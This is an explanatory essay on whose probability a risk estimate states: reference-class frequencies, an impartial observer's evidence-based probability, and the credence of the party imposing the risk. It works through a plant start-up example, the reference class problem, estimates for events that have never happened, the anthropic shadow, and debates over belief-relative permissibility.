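# Whose probability a risk estimate states: reference-class frequencies, reasonable observers and the beliefs of those who impose the risk

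## The question and the three kinds of probability

A risk estimate states how probable it is that an act or a system will cause harm. Engineers make such estimates for reactors and bridges, doctors make them for patients, and some AI developers now publish risk reports on their own systems. An estimate of 1% can mean that similar things have gone wrong 1% of the time, that a competent and impartial outsider would put the probability of harm at 1%, or that the people who create the risk put it at 1% themselves. These three probabilities can differ widely for the same act, and when they do, a reader who mistakes one for another will misjudge the danger.

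### A new plant

Suppose a firm is about to start up a new type of plant. Engineers have records of similar start-ups, and in the most similar class, 2% failed and injured someone. The plant has passed the firm's test. The managers take that result at face value and believe the probability of a failure that injures someone is 0.1%. An impartial observer with the same records and test result allows that the test may be misleading and puts the probability at about 1%. "The risk" of this start-up could therefore mean any of three probabilities, the largest of which is twenty times the smallest.

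The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The firm and the observer both start with 2% as their *prior*, the probability they hold before taking the new evidence, here the pass, into account. How far the pass should change that probability depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a pass if the plant is going to fail, divided by the probability of a pass if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the revised odds as the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

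The managers think a plant that will fail would pass only one time in twenty, while a sound plant would always pass, so their ratio is 1/20. The observer uses a ratio of 1/2.

- Firm: 1/49 × 1/20 = 1/980. Odds of 1 to 980 are a probability of 1/981, or about 0.1%.
- Observer: 1/49 × 1/2 = 1/98. Odds of 1 to 98 are a probability of 1/99, or about 1%.

The whole tenfold gap comes from the likelihood ratio, which the firm puts at 1/20 and the observer at 1/2. The observer could reasonably reach 1/2 by giving a probability of 9/19, a little under a half, to the possibility that the test misses whatever makes plants of the new type fail. In that case a bad plant passes as easily as a sound one. The test works as the firm supposes with probability 10/19, and a bad plant then passes one time in twenty. Overall, a bad plant passes with probability 9/19 + (10/19 × 1/20), which is exactly 1/2. Even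 if the firm claimed a ratio of 1/1,000, the observer's figure would fall only from 1.01% to 0.96%, provided the observer's doubt about the test stayed the same.

Of the observer's 1%, 18 parts in 19 come from the possibility that the test is worthless, and the rest comes from the possibility that a good test passed a bad plant. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) argues more generally, without numbers, that for non-experts the possibility that the experts are wrong may well be the dominant part of the risk.

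### The three notions in symbols

To start the plant is a *risk imposition*, an act that exposes others to a possible harm, whether or not the harm follows. (Where none follows, philosophers speak of a "pure" risk imposition; Martin Smith, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, asks what right of the exposed person such an act could infringe.) The firm is the *imposer*. Write H for the event that the start-up fails and injures someone, E_O for the observer's evidence and E_A for the evidence of the acting party, the firm. The three figures are then:

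- the reference-class frequency, n(harm)/n(class) = 2%
- the observer's probability, Pr(H given E_O) ≈ 1%
- the imposer's credence, Cr(H given E_A) ≈ 0.1%

A frequency is the number of start-ups in the class that did harm divided by the total number of start-ups in the class. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid calls this "enumerative probability" and classes it as a property of groups. To apply it to this plant, somebody must decide which group the plant belongs to, which raises what philosophers call the reference class problem.

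A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that follows the rules of probability. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two risk analysts from the nuclear field, use "probability" only for this idea and "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials. They define the scale with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who assigns an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. By this standard, the managers are as confident of a failure as they would be of drawing one particular coupon, and the observer is as confident as they would be of drawing any one of ten chosen coupons.

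Cr is the firm's actual way of getting from evidence to belief, including any poor judgement, and Pr is the way a competent and impartial judge would do it. The judge can be hypothetical, much like the "reasonable person" in law, but the 1% figure has no definite meaning until someone specifies the judge's evidence and starting assumptions. The figure is then *evidence-relative*, meaning that whether it is correct depends on what the stated evidence supports, not on what the managers think or how the start-up turns out.

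Alan Hájek's survey, *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002), makes a similar division. He lists the concepts of how far evidence supports a claim, how confident an agent is, and a physical probability that applies to things in the world independently of what anyone thinks. Frequency is one of several accounts of the physical concept.

Readers of public risk statements often have to guess which of these kinds of probability is meant. Dawid's examples include a 2013 newspaper article in which the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that she carried a faulty gene and that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, adding that the risk differs from woman to woman. The figure could be the share of carriers who develop the disease, or it could be her doctors' confidence about her in particular. Another example is Barack Obama's remark, after the raid that killed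 Osama bin Laden, that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was in the house. It is hard to read this figure as a frequency, because it is unclear what similar cases anyone could have counted. It could still be either Obama's own credence or his view of what the intelligence supported.

### Different evidence, different reasoning

The observer's probability can differ from the imposer's credence because the two have different evidence or because they reason differently from the same evidence. In the example, the managers and the observer have the same evidence, but the managers trust the test more.

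In a different version of the story, the managers reason exactly as the observer does but also know of a cracked weld that they have told nobody about. Cracks of this kind are four times as common in plants that fail as in plants that do not. If the crack has no bearing on whether a plant passes the test, the managers' odds of failure are 1/98 × 4, a probability of about 3.9%. The observer, who does not know about the weld, still says 1%, so this time the imposer's figure is both higher and better informed.

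Kaplan and Garrick's best-known example is of this second sort. Some people in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked the man whether putting his hand in was a risk, he would have said "of course not", but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is "relative to the observer". They dislike the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests that there is also an absolute risk, which they say "always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk" on inspection.

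Later in the paper, however, they hold that two rational observers with the same total information must arrive at the same quantification of risk, and that risk is objective in that sense. They take this idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Kaplan repeated it in a 1996 lecture to the Society for Risk Analysis, published as *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997). He said that probability is the degree of confidence that follows from the evidence through Bayes' theorem, and that personality plays no part in it.

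If that is right, only a difference in evidence can justify two different figures, and either the firm or the observer has made a mistake in the original plant example. The mailbox example is not enough to establish this, because the people who know about the snake have a crucial fact that the man lacks, and he would adopt their figure as soon as he learned it. The managers and the observer have read the same test report and disagree about how much weight to give a pass, so neither has that kind of advantage over the other.

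Bayes' theorem cannot settle the disagreement, because the likelihood ratio is one of its inputs. Kaplan and Garrick's view fits their own worked example better. They estimate how often the turbine at one power plant trips (shuts itself down). The prior comes from general engineering knowledge and the record of similar plants, and the new evidence is the number of trips at the plant itself over a known period. A standard statistical model gives the likelihood for such a count, and two analysts who accept the model will agree on it. Analysts have no such model for a single favourable test on a new type of plant.

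Philosophers disagree about whether evidence always fixes one rational answer. The view that it does is called the Uniqueness Thesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it at one end of a spectrum. At the other end is the view that a person's credences need only obey the rules of probability and change properly with new evidence. By that looser standard, both the managers and the observer may be rational. Someone who publishes a figure as "what a reasonable observer would believe" must therefore either defend Uniqueness or state which reasonable observer they have in mind.

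### Why "the true risk" does not end the question

It is hard to say what the true risk is, though it is natural to treat all three figures as estimates of it and the nearest one as the best. Suppose the plant is finished and everything that will decide the outcome is already in place. Someone who knew all of it would put the probability of failure at 1 if the start-up is going to fail and at 0 if it is not.

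In criminal cases, courts in the United States often ask how "objectively" probable a harm was, as the California Supreme Court did in the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs mauled a neighbour to death. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, sets out the theorists' objection that a court that took every fact into account would always arrive at 1 or 0, because the world is deterministic at the scale of dogs and houses. The court can reach an intermediate figure only by leaving some facts out, so it has to choose which. It can use what a reasonable person would have known, or what the defendant believed. Johnson proposes using what the defendant *knew*, which excludes both false beliefs and unknown facts. Applied to the plant, this would presumably include the pass, which the managers know about, and exclude their trust in the test if that trust is misplaced.

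In an essay in Scientific American, the statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a coin to show that a probability depends on what a person knows. He flips it, peeks at it, covers it and asks for your probability of heads. Yours is still one half, but his is now 0 or 1, even though the coin hasn't changed since it landed. He adds that a forecast probability of rain, unlike a forecast temperature, has no true value to compare it with. De Finetti, the Italian founder of the school that treats probability as personal belief, had earlier claimed that "probability does not exist". According to Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world.

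A single outcome is also a poor basis for choosing between the figures. If the start-up goes well, the firm's 0.1% will have been closer to the outcome than the observer's 1%, even if the managers made it up. If 1% is about right for start-ups like this one, the firm will look like the better judge about 99 times in 100. A fairer test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but it requires many forecasts, and a firm that starts one plant of a new type has made only one.

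Some philosophers hold that, besides the omniscient judge's 0 or 1 and mere belief, there is *objective chance*, a probability that belongs to the physical set-up whatever anyone thinks. For example, a radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years. David Lewis denied that anything governed by deterministic laws can have a chance strictly between 0 and 1, while Barry Loewer has argued that it can. Even if the plant has such a chance, no instrument displays it, so anyone who publishes a figure for it is publishing a judgement from evidence, and one can still ask whose judgement it is.

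### Whose probability, and of which event

Two people may also give different figures because they are talking about different events. "The risk of the plant" might mean the probability that it fails at start-up, that it fails at some point in thirty years, or that it kills somebody. Kaplan and Garrick avoid this confusion by defining risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario (what can go wrong), its likelihood and its consequence (how much damage it does). They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it gives a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. Hansson, who counts five technical senses of "risk", says that this formula is nonetheless the standard meaning in professional risk analysis. Three of his five senses are not quantities: the unwanted event, its cause, and the fact that someone decides under known probabilities.

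The two questions are easy to confuse because the numbers can coincide. Suppose the observer thinks one injurious failure in ten would kill someone. The observer's probability of a fatal failure is then about 0.1%, which is also the managers' probability of an injurious failure. A newspaper that printed both figures would report that the firm and its independent critic agree, even though their probabilities for any event they both consider differ by a factor of ten.

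Knowledge can also change how likely an event is. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness among the safeguards that reduce risk, because a hole in the road around the corner is less of a danger to a driver who knows about it. The danger falls because that driver slows down, which makes a crash less likely. By contrast, a bystander who learns about the snake and keeps quiet changes only his own probability that the man will be bitten, and the man is as likely to be bitten as before.

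## Frequencies in a reference class

The 2% in the plant example is the share of similar start-ups that failed and injured someone. Engineers who chose a different class or counted a different harm could have reached a different figure, so a "failure rate" is incomplete without the class, the harm and the unit (per launch, per year, per hour). Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, imagines a country where people walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year, with 365 serious accidents. The frequency is one accident per million hours, whether or not anyone collects the statistics.

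Much of the appeal of frequencies is that they don't depend on what anyone believes. A firm and a neighbour who opposes it will get the same answer once they agree on the class and the harm, whatever answer either would prefer. Anyone who has the records can check the count. People can also score a frequency as a forecast by comparing it with what happens in the next cases.

For rare harms, though, scoring is a weak test of a forecast. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 2 of the next 100 start-ups fail. A forecast of 2% for each start-up scores 0.0196, and a forecast of 0.1% scores about 0.01996. The second forecast is too low by a factor of twenty, but its score is less than 2% worse.

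### One person in three classes

The main difficulty is that every case belongs to many classes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with a story that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger adapted. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. Ten of the 1,000 are former boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadian, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only person who is both Canadian and a former scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if the reference class is the whole crowd, 10% if it is the former scouts and 33% if it is the Canadians.

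These counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must be in both groups, and Alfred is the only person who is. Anyone who had picked one class and used its rate would have missed this. If 20 people had paid instead of 10, the three rates would be 98%, 10% and 33%, and the counts would not settle whether Alfred paid.

The *reference class problem* arises when a case belongs to two classes with different rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard statement of the problem in 1949. A new rocket can count as one of all rockets or only as one of its own design. A forecaster who treats advanced AI as one more new technology has already chosen new technologies as the reference class.

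### Why other kinds of probability do not escape

Philosophers have usually raised the reference class problem as an objection to defining probability as frequency. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the main rival accounts have their own versions of it.

On the *classical* account, a probability is the number of favourable possibilities divided by the number of all equally possible ones, so someone must first decide how to divide up the possibilities. In Dawid's example of tossing two coins, the probability of two heads is 1/3 if the possibilities are "no heads, one head, two heads", but 1/4 if they are the four ordered pairs. The classical account gives no reason to prefer the second list.

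*Logical* probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. It depends on the evidence, so the same claim has one probability given "Alfred is a scout" and another given "Alfred is a Canadian". A *propensity* is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. If this means a tendency to produce the outcome at a certain rate over repetitions of the set-up, someone has to specify which conditions count as a repetition.

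*Subjectivists* treat probability as degree of belief. If they allow any beliefs that obey the rules of probability, they avoid the reference class problem but have no grounds to object to someone who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow. If they require beliefs to fit the known frequencies, they must say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, uses this point against a proposal to treat a patient's risk as the doctor's credence. A woman may belong to a population in which 3% have a heart attack within ten years, and she may also be a diabetic and an athlete. Treating her risk as the doctor's credence does not determine what that credence should be.

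Hájek accepts that some versions of each account avoid the problem, but he thinks they do so by having so little content that it is unclear why anyone should let probability guide their actions.

He also separates two problems. The *metaphysical* problem is what the probability of an event is, given that it seems to vary with the class. Hájek's solution is that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. All three of Alfred's rates are then correct, because each is the probability that he did not pay given a different description of him, and there is no further fact about "the" probability that could make any of them wrong. The *epistemological* problem is which of these probabilities someone should rely on when they have to act, and Hájek concedes that his solution leaves it open. An engineer who publishes "2%, among start-ups of this class" has made a definite claim,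 but a neighbour of the plant still has to decide whether to rely on the figure for that class.

### From groups to individuals, and back

Dawid tries to derive individual risks from group rates, which is the usual direction, and group rates from individual risks. A frequentist may apply a group's rate to one member if the cases are repetitions under identical conditions, but people and power plants never meet that condition. Someone who starts from degrees of belief needs only *exchangeability*, which means that they consider every ordering of a given number of failures and successes equally probable. De Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs must be certain that the failure rate would approach some limit over an endless series of cases. If they learned that limit and nothing else, they should adopt it as their probability for each case.

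Exchangeability is a judgement made in partial ignorance, so more knowledge can invalidate it. In Dawid's example, a student called Karl, who fails 5% of his examinations, is about to sit a statistics examination that 40% of students fail. Someone who cannot tell the examinations apart can justify a 5% probability that Karl will fail, and someone who cannot tell the students apart can justify 40%. Someone who has all the results should combine them, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how.

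In the other direction, a forecaster begins with a probability for each individual, obtained by any method, and outsiders test these forecasts against group outcomes. The simplest test, whether the average forecast matches the overall rate, is too easy to pass. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes without knowing anything about the weather, but fails if the test covers only odd-numbered days. Dawid's strictest test therefore requires the average forecast to match the rate in every subset of cases that someone could pick out using only the information the forecaster had.

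If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must converge as cases accumulate. Outcomes in groups therefore nearly determine the individual probabilities, without anyone having to choose a reference class.

But the test works only in the long run. A forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of individuals and still pass, so the test never determines the probability for one plant. No method can guarantee forecasts that will pass. The probabilities are also always relative to the information used, so a forecaster who knows more will have different ones. For decisions such as parole, Dawid suggests that forecasters might deliberately use only a few characteristics. The forecasts then ignore some relevant facts, but there are enough similar cases to check them.

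Roth and Tolbert get a more practical result for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and they often disagree by more than some margin ε. Among the patients for whom the first model's figure is higher by more than ε, the two average forecasts also differ by more than ε, so the actual rate of return must differ from at least one of them by more than ε/2. If this group is large enough to measure that rate, the data will show that at least one model is wrong, and the analyst can correct it. If the group is too small, the analyst can use the patients for whom the second model's figure is higher by more than ε. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, which cannot fall below zero, so the process ends with two models that rarely disagree by more than ε.

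In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 cases are enough for two models to agree to within 5 percentage points for 95% of patients. That margin is too wide to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. By the same formula, a margin of half a percentage point would require about 3,000 times as many cases. Roth and Tolbert also say that no amount of data solves the problem for a single individual.

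### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is good advice when each candidate class contains the next, as with "men", "men over fifty" and "male smokers over fifty". It doesn't determine which class to use for Alfred, because neither the scouts nor the Canadians are a subset of the other.

Even with nested classes, someone has to decide how much reliability to give up for a closer match. Suppose the records cover 100 start-ups with 2 failures, and the 10 most similar start-ups had none. The narrow class has a failure rate of zero, but ten successes in a row would not be very surprising even if a quarter of such plants failed (a probability of about 6%). If the class contains only the plant itself, the frequency will be 0 or 1, and nobody will know which until the start-up is over.

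Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter standard, that the class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the rate. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody can verify this with finite data, because there are always more ways to divide the class.

More recently, the legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009) that courts choose between reference classes by treating them as rival statistical models and comparing them with a standard criterion. One such criterion, Akaike's, is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of rates the model estimates and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting rates. The lowest score is best, so a model that splits the cases into smaller classes has to fit the data well enough to offset the increase in 2k from its extra rates.

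Suppose that of 100 plants, one contractor built 20, including the only two that failed. A model with a single failure rate of 2% scores 21.6. A model with one rate for this contractor (10%) and another for everyone else (0%) scores 17.0, so it is better by this criterion. Suppose also that those 20 plants were the only ones run at high pressure. Splitting the plants by pressure then gives the same two groups and the same score. When the contractor builds its first low-pressure plant, the contractor model gives a risk of 10% and the pressure model gives 0%. No statistical criterion can distinguish the two models on these records. An engineer who understands why the two plants failed might be able to choose between them, but would be relying on a judgement about causes, not on a frequency.

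### Burri's case against individual risks

Burri uses difficulties of this kind to argue against the view, held by many philosophers, that it is permissible to expose others to a danger if, among other things, the probability of harm is small enough. She thinks such principles should not mention the size of an individual's risk at all. Her argument has six steps.

1. These principles are about what someone may do on the evidence available to them. "Probability" in them should therefore mean the credence that a conscientious and statistically skilled reasoner would have on that evidence.
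2. Such a reasoner will usually think that more factors matter in the particular case than the evidence allows anyone to quantify.
3. When that happens, the reasoner will usually decline to give a number, or even a narrow range.
4. The individual risk is therefore often indeterminate, and anyone who tries to work it out faces a long and open-ended piece of research.
5. A principle meant to guide people fails if they cannot apply it. A principle meant to explain what makes acts wrong fails if it leaves the permissibility of everyday acts unsettled.
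6. So principles of permissible risk imposition should not refer to quantified individual risks.

Burri's example is the owner of a pit bull called Faustus. From national figures, the owner calculates that an hour of dog-walking has a probability of 0.00000137 of causing an accident. But the breed has a dangerous reputation and the neighbourhood is crowded, while Faustus is good-natured and nearly always on a leash, and the owner is experienced. Burri imagines the owner guessing how much to adjust for these facts, multiplying by 10 for the breed and by 2 for the crowds, then dividing by 5, 2 and 2 for the other three. These guesses cancel exactly, so the estimate is still the national average. Burri says the evidence might show that the true factor for the breed is 1,000, which would make the estimate a hundred times higher.

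Burri assumes that the right reference class takes account of every factor the reasoner thinks relevant, but nobody has measured the effects of most of those factors. This difficulty is not quite the reference class problem.

The example makes step 2 very plausible, but step 3 is open to attack. Burri allows that a reasoner can sometimes set a limit on a risk without knowing the exact figure. For example, Lisa, an experienced handler, walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the country. All these factors lower the risk, so the national average is an upper bound for her. Burri thinks this reasoning fails when some factors raise the risk and others lower it, as they do for Faustus. But it fails only if nobody can put a limit on how much the bad factors raise the risk, and often somebody can.

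A wide range is also enough for many moral verdicts. Burri quotes James Lenman's comparison between a driver who imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on the people he passes and a man whose kitchen explosions impose a one-in-ten risk on his neighbours. She objects that Lenman stipulates these numbers. But even if each could be wrong by up to a factor of 100, the driver's risk is at most 1 in 10,000 and the other man's is at least 1 in 1,000. Any limit between those figures still permits the drive and forbids the explosions. The best reply to Burri is therefore that a principle can refer to individual risk without requiring a precise figure for it. The principle leaves a case unsettled only when the limit falls inside the range, and then the evidence may not settle the case either.

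Devanesan holds that a group's rate is a rational credence for one of its members if the rate is all that anyone knows. But where a patient takes two drugs and nobody knows how they interact, he says no credence would be rational.

Burri would have people follow society's rules of care, which rest on data about whole populations, and depart from them when their own circumstances clearly call for it. Bill, a novice owner, should not adopt an aggressive pit bull that could overpower him, even if he would obey every leash law. This seems right, but surely because Bill is much more likely than most owners to let somebody get hurt, which is a judgement about individual risk without a number. Burri can accept that, since it is the number she objects to. Her proposal is harder to extend to new activities, because she offers it for those that law or custom already regulates well. The first plant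 of its type may have neither population data nor tested rules behind it.

### Events that have never happened

Frequencies are least informative when the harm has never occurred. If a procedure has run 98 times without a failure, there are at least three ways to estimate the probability of failure from this record.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0/98 | 0 |
| Laplace's rule | (0 + 1)/(98 + 2) | 1% |
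| 95% upper bound ("rule of three") | 3/98 | about 3% |

Of the three, only the raw rate is a reference-class frequency. It correctly describes the 98 trials, but as a forecast it would mean that failure is impossible.

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. In an urn that Dawid describes, these are the two starting balls, one for success and one for failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. After 98 successes the urn holds 99 success balls and one failure ball, so the probability of failure on the next draw is 1 in 100. This is the credence of someone who began by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and therefore gave the first trial a 50% chance of failing.

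Few people would start there for a bridge or a vaccine. If the urn begins with 1 failure ball in 50, the estimated chance of failure after 98 successes is 0.7%. If it begins with 20 in 1,000, the same 2% held with more confidence, the estimate is 1.8%. These figures all use the same record and differ because of what the observer believed beforehand.

The upper bound is the failure rate above which a run of 98 trials with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^98. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 3.0%, and 3/98 is a convenient approximation. This 3% bound is not the probability that the next trial will fail.

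### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

All three calculations assume that any past failure would be in the record. This is false for some catastrophes, because if an event had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates from the historical record are systematically too low for catastrophes that observers could not survive, such as large asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 10% chance per century of a catastrophe that kills everyone, about 120 would still have inhabitants after 20 centuries. Historians on all of those planets would find no such catastrophe in their past, and they would be wrong to infer that the danger is small.

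Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this is a selection bias like *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. The dispute depends on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Suppose the chance per century were 0.1% instead of 10%. About 980 of the 1,000 planets would then still have inhabitants. Someone who began with no preference between the two rates should now favour the lower one by 980 to 120, or about 8 to 1, if they reason that their own planet would probably be dead by now if the danger were high. If they instead take survival for granted, because only survivors can ask the question, they will reason that a clean record was certain at either rate and stay at 1 to 1.

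In symbols, with p as the chance per century and n as the number of centuries, the disagreement is over which of two probabilities belongs in Bayes' theorem:

- Pr(clean record given p and that observers survived) = 1
- Pr(clean record and surviving observers given p) = (1 − p)^n

Someone who uses only the first learns nothing from any length of survival, which is hard to accept. If each failure in the 98 trials would have killed everyone, a person who started from Laplace's assumption would still put the chance of death on the next trial at 50%, however many trials they had survived. A high risk does seem to make survival unlikely, and if so, survival is evidence against a high risk. On either view, a count of zero does not show that the risk is zero.

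Some records avoid the dispute. An asteroid that hits the Moon leaves a crater whether or not anyone on Earth survives the same bombardment, so astronomers can estimate the rate of impacts without relying on Earth's history. Nobody has a similar record for a catastrophe that only a new human technology could cause.

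## The belief of the party imposing the risk

A party with no record of past cases must still decide whether to impose a risk, and it bases that decision on its own credence. The managers of the new plant had a credence of 0.1%.

A person's credence may differ from the probability they state. A manager who privately puts the probability of failure at 1% may tell the neighbours 0.1% to keep them calm, or 5% so that nobody can later accuse her of hiding anything. A publicly stated probability, including one that the head of an AI company gives in an interview, is therefore only evidence of what the speaker believes.

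A person's bets also do not always match their credence. In theory, a manager whose credence is 0.1% should pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the plant fails. But if she would also lose her job in a failure, she may pay $5, because that is when she would most need the money. A colleague might refuse the ticket at any price because a bet on failure would look terrible.

A credence can also differ from what the evidence supports, for example if the managers trust the test too much. *Chance as a Guide to Life* introduces the choice between credence and evidential support with Bishop Butler's remark that probability is "the very guide in life". The remark could mean that people should do what has the best expected consequences relative to their own beliefs, or that they should rely on a claim to the extent that the evidence supports it.

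### Jill's three drugs

Much of the debate starts from a case that Jackson (1991) used in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* to argue that what someone ought to do depends on more than the facts. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has concluded from the literature that drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which.

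Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, attaches illustrative values to a version of the case. With Jackson's letters for the drugs, they are:

| Option | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +75 | +75 | +75 |
| Drug B | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| No treatment | −50 | −50 | −50 |

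Jackson concludes that Jill ought to prescribe drug A because it has the highest expected value, although she knows for certain that another drug would do more good. If B is the cure, that fact cannot guide her because she is not aware of it, and Jackson thinks that ethics needs "a story from the inside of an agent".

Which drug Jill should prescribe also depends on which probabilities go into the calculation. If p is the probability that drug B is the cure, B beats drug A only if 100p − 100(1 − p) > 75, or p > 0.875. Suppose the literature gives no reason to favour either drug, but Jill has a hunch about B and a credence of 0.95. B then has an expected value of 90 relative to her credence, so she should prescribe it, but relative to the literature she should still prescribe A.

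It is unclear which of these answers Jackson would give. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, reads him as committed to the agent's actual beliefs, but thinks his phrase "subjective probability function" could mean either the probabilities Jill actually assigns or the ones she would rationally assign in her position. The two presumably coincide in Jackson's example, because Jill has considered the literature carefully.

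*An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value* (Oddie and Menzies 1992) proposes using objective chances instead. Suppose the patient's blood type determines which drug will cure him. The chance that B is the cure is then already 1 or 0, and the best option is B or C, never A. But Jill cannot act on a chance she does not know. She can at most average over the values it might have. If she gives 1 and 0 equal weight, the average is one half, which leads her back to drug A. That average is a credence, though it may be her estimate of a chance.

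### Why only belief can guide

On a *belief-relative* account of permissibility, whether someone may impose a risk depends on how probable they believe the harm is. The argument for this account has four premises.

1. A principle about imposing risk should be one that imposers can follow when they act.
2. Nothing can guide imposers except what they believe at that moment.
3. The principle has to take those beliefs as given.
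4. The probability that guides the imposer is also the size of the risk to everyone else.

If all four are true, the risk an act imposes is the imposer's credence that it will do harm, and the act is permissible if that credence is low enough given what is at stake.

A case that Mason adapts from the philosopher Holly Smith makes the second premise look plausible. Jill now has to choose among three treatments. With the first, the patient will probably lose a foot. One of the others will cure him and the other will kill him, and Jill knows that she could work out which is which if she were a more reasonable doctor. The first treatment is therefore wrong by the standard of a reasonable doctor. But Jill cannot become that doctor in time, and if she picked one of the other two she would be gambling with the patient's life. Mason accepts that people in Jill's position need a subjective "ought"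 that takes account of their limitations. She denies that this refutes the reasonable doctor's standard, which defines the goal even if Jill cannot identify it.

The imposer's credence also matters for a practical reason: the imposer often has evidence that nobody else has, as did the managers who kept quiet about the cracked weld. An outsider who learned only their figure of 3.9% would have a valuable warning, but the weld report would be more useful, because the figure alone does not show whether it was based on a crack or on a bad mood.

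Feldman doubts that agents have the numbers needed to calculate expected value. A doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in any dose or combination, and each choice has thousands of possible outcomes. If someone described one of these outcomes and asked her exactly how good it would be, she would have no number in mind. Feldman is talking about whole futures. An imposer may well have a rough credence about a single harm, such as an injury at start-up, though some imposers will never have thought about it.

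### The careless optimist

Suppose a driver has had three letters from garages warning him about his brakes. He is optimistic and puts the probability that the brakes will fail on today's trip at 1 in 1,000,000. A competent judge who read the letters would put it at 1 in 50. On the belief-relative account, the driver imposes a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 on the people he passes, so he is permitted to drive.

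In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek calls subjective accounts of risk "suitably practical but insufficiently normative". As Kenneth Simons writes in a review for Jotwell, Oberdiek objects that these accounts cannot explain why anyone would fault a person who thinks his conduct is low-risk but has failed to respond to evidence that it is not. The driver is such a person. He can be guided by more than his present belief, because the letters are in his glove compartment and he could read them again before he sets off.

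A defender can reply that forming the belief carelessly was a separate fault, and that it is permissible for the driver to drive given what he believes. This reply works better for the lifeguard in *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023). She pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard CPR because she doesn't know that there is a special procedure for infants. The infant dies, and the special procedure would have saved it. If she doesn't know because she skipped the training, for example, it makes sense to fault her for that, since she did her best at the poolside.

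The driver's fault is not confined to the past in this way. To call his belief careless, the defender also has to compare his probability of one in a million with the probability the letters support. The belief-relative account therefore needs an evidence-relative probability to identify the separate fault, which is also the probability a passenger would want to know.

### The agent who avoids finding out

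W. K. Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner who is about to send an old emigrant ship to sea. He has doubts about the ship and wonders whether to pay for an overhaul. He overcomes his doubts by telling himself that it has survived many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board. He sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails, but it sinks, and he collects the insurance.

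A principle does not have to take the imposer's beliefs as given here, because the shipowner worked to acquire his. Suppose he first thought there was a 5% chance that the ship would sink with 200 people on board, an expected loss of ten lives, and then persuaded himself that the chance was 0.01%, an expected loss of one-fiftieth of a life. The belief-relative account could forbid the voyage before he changed his mind and permit it afterwards, even though the ship was unchanged.

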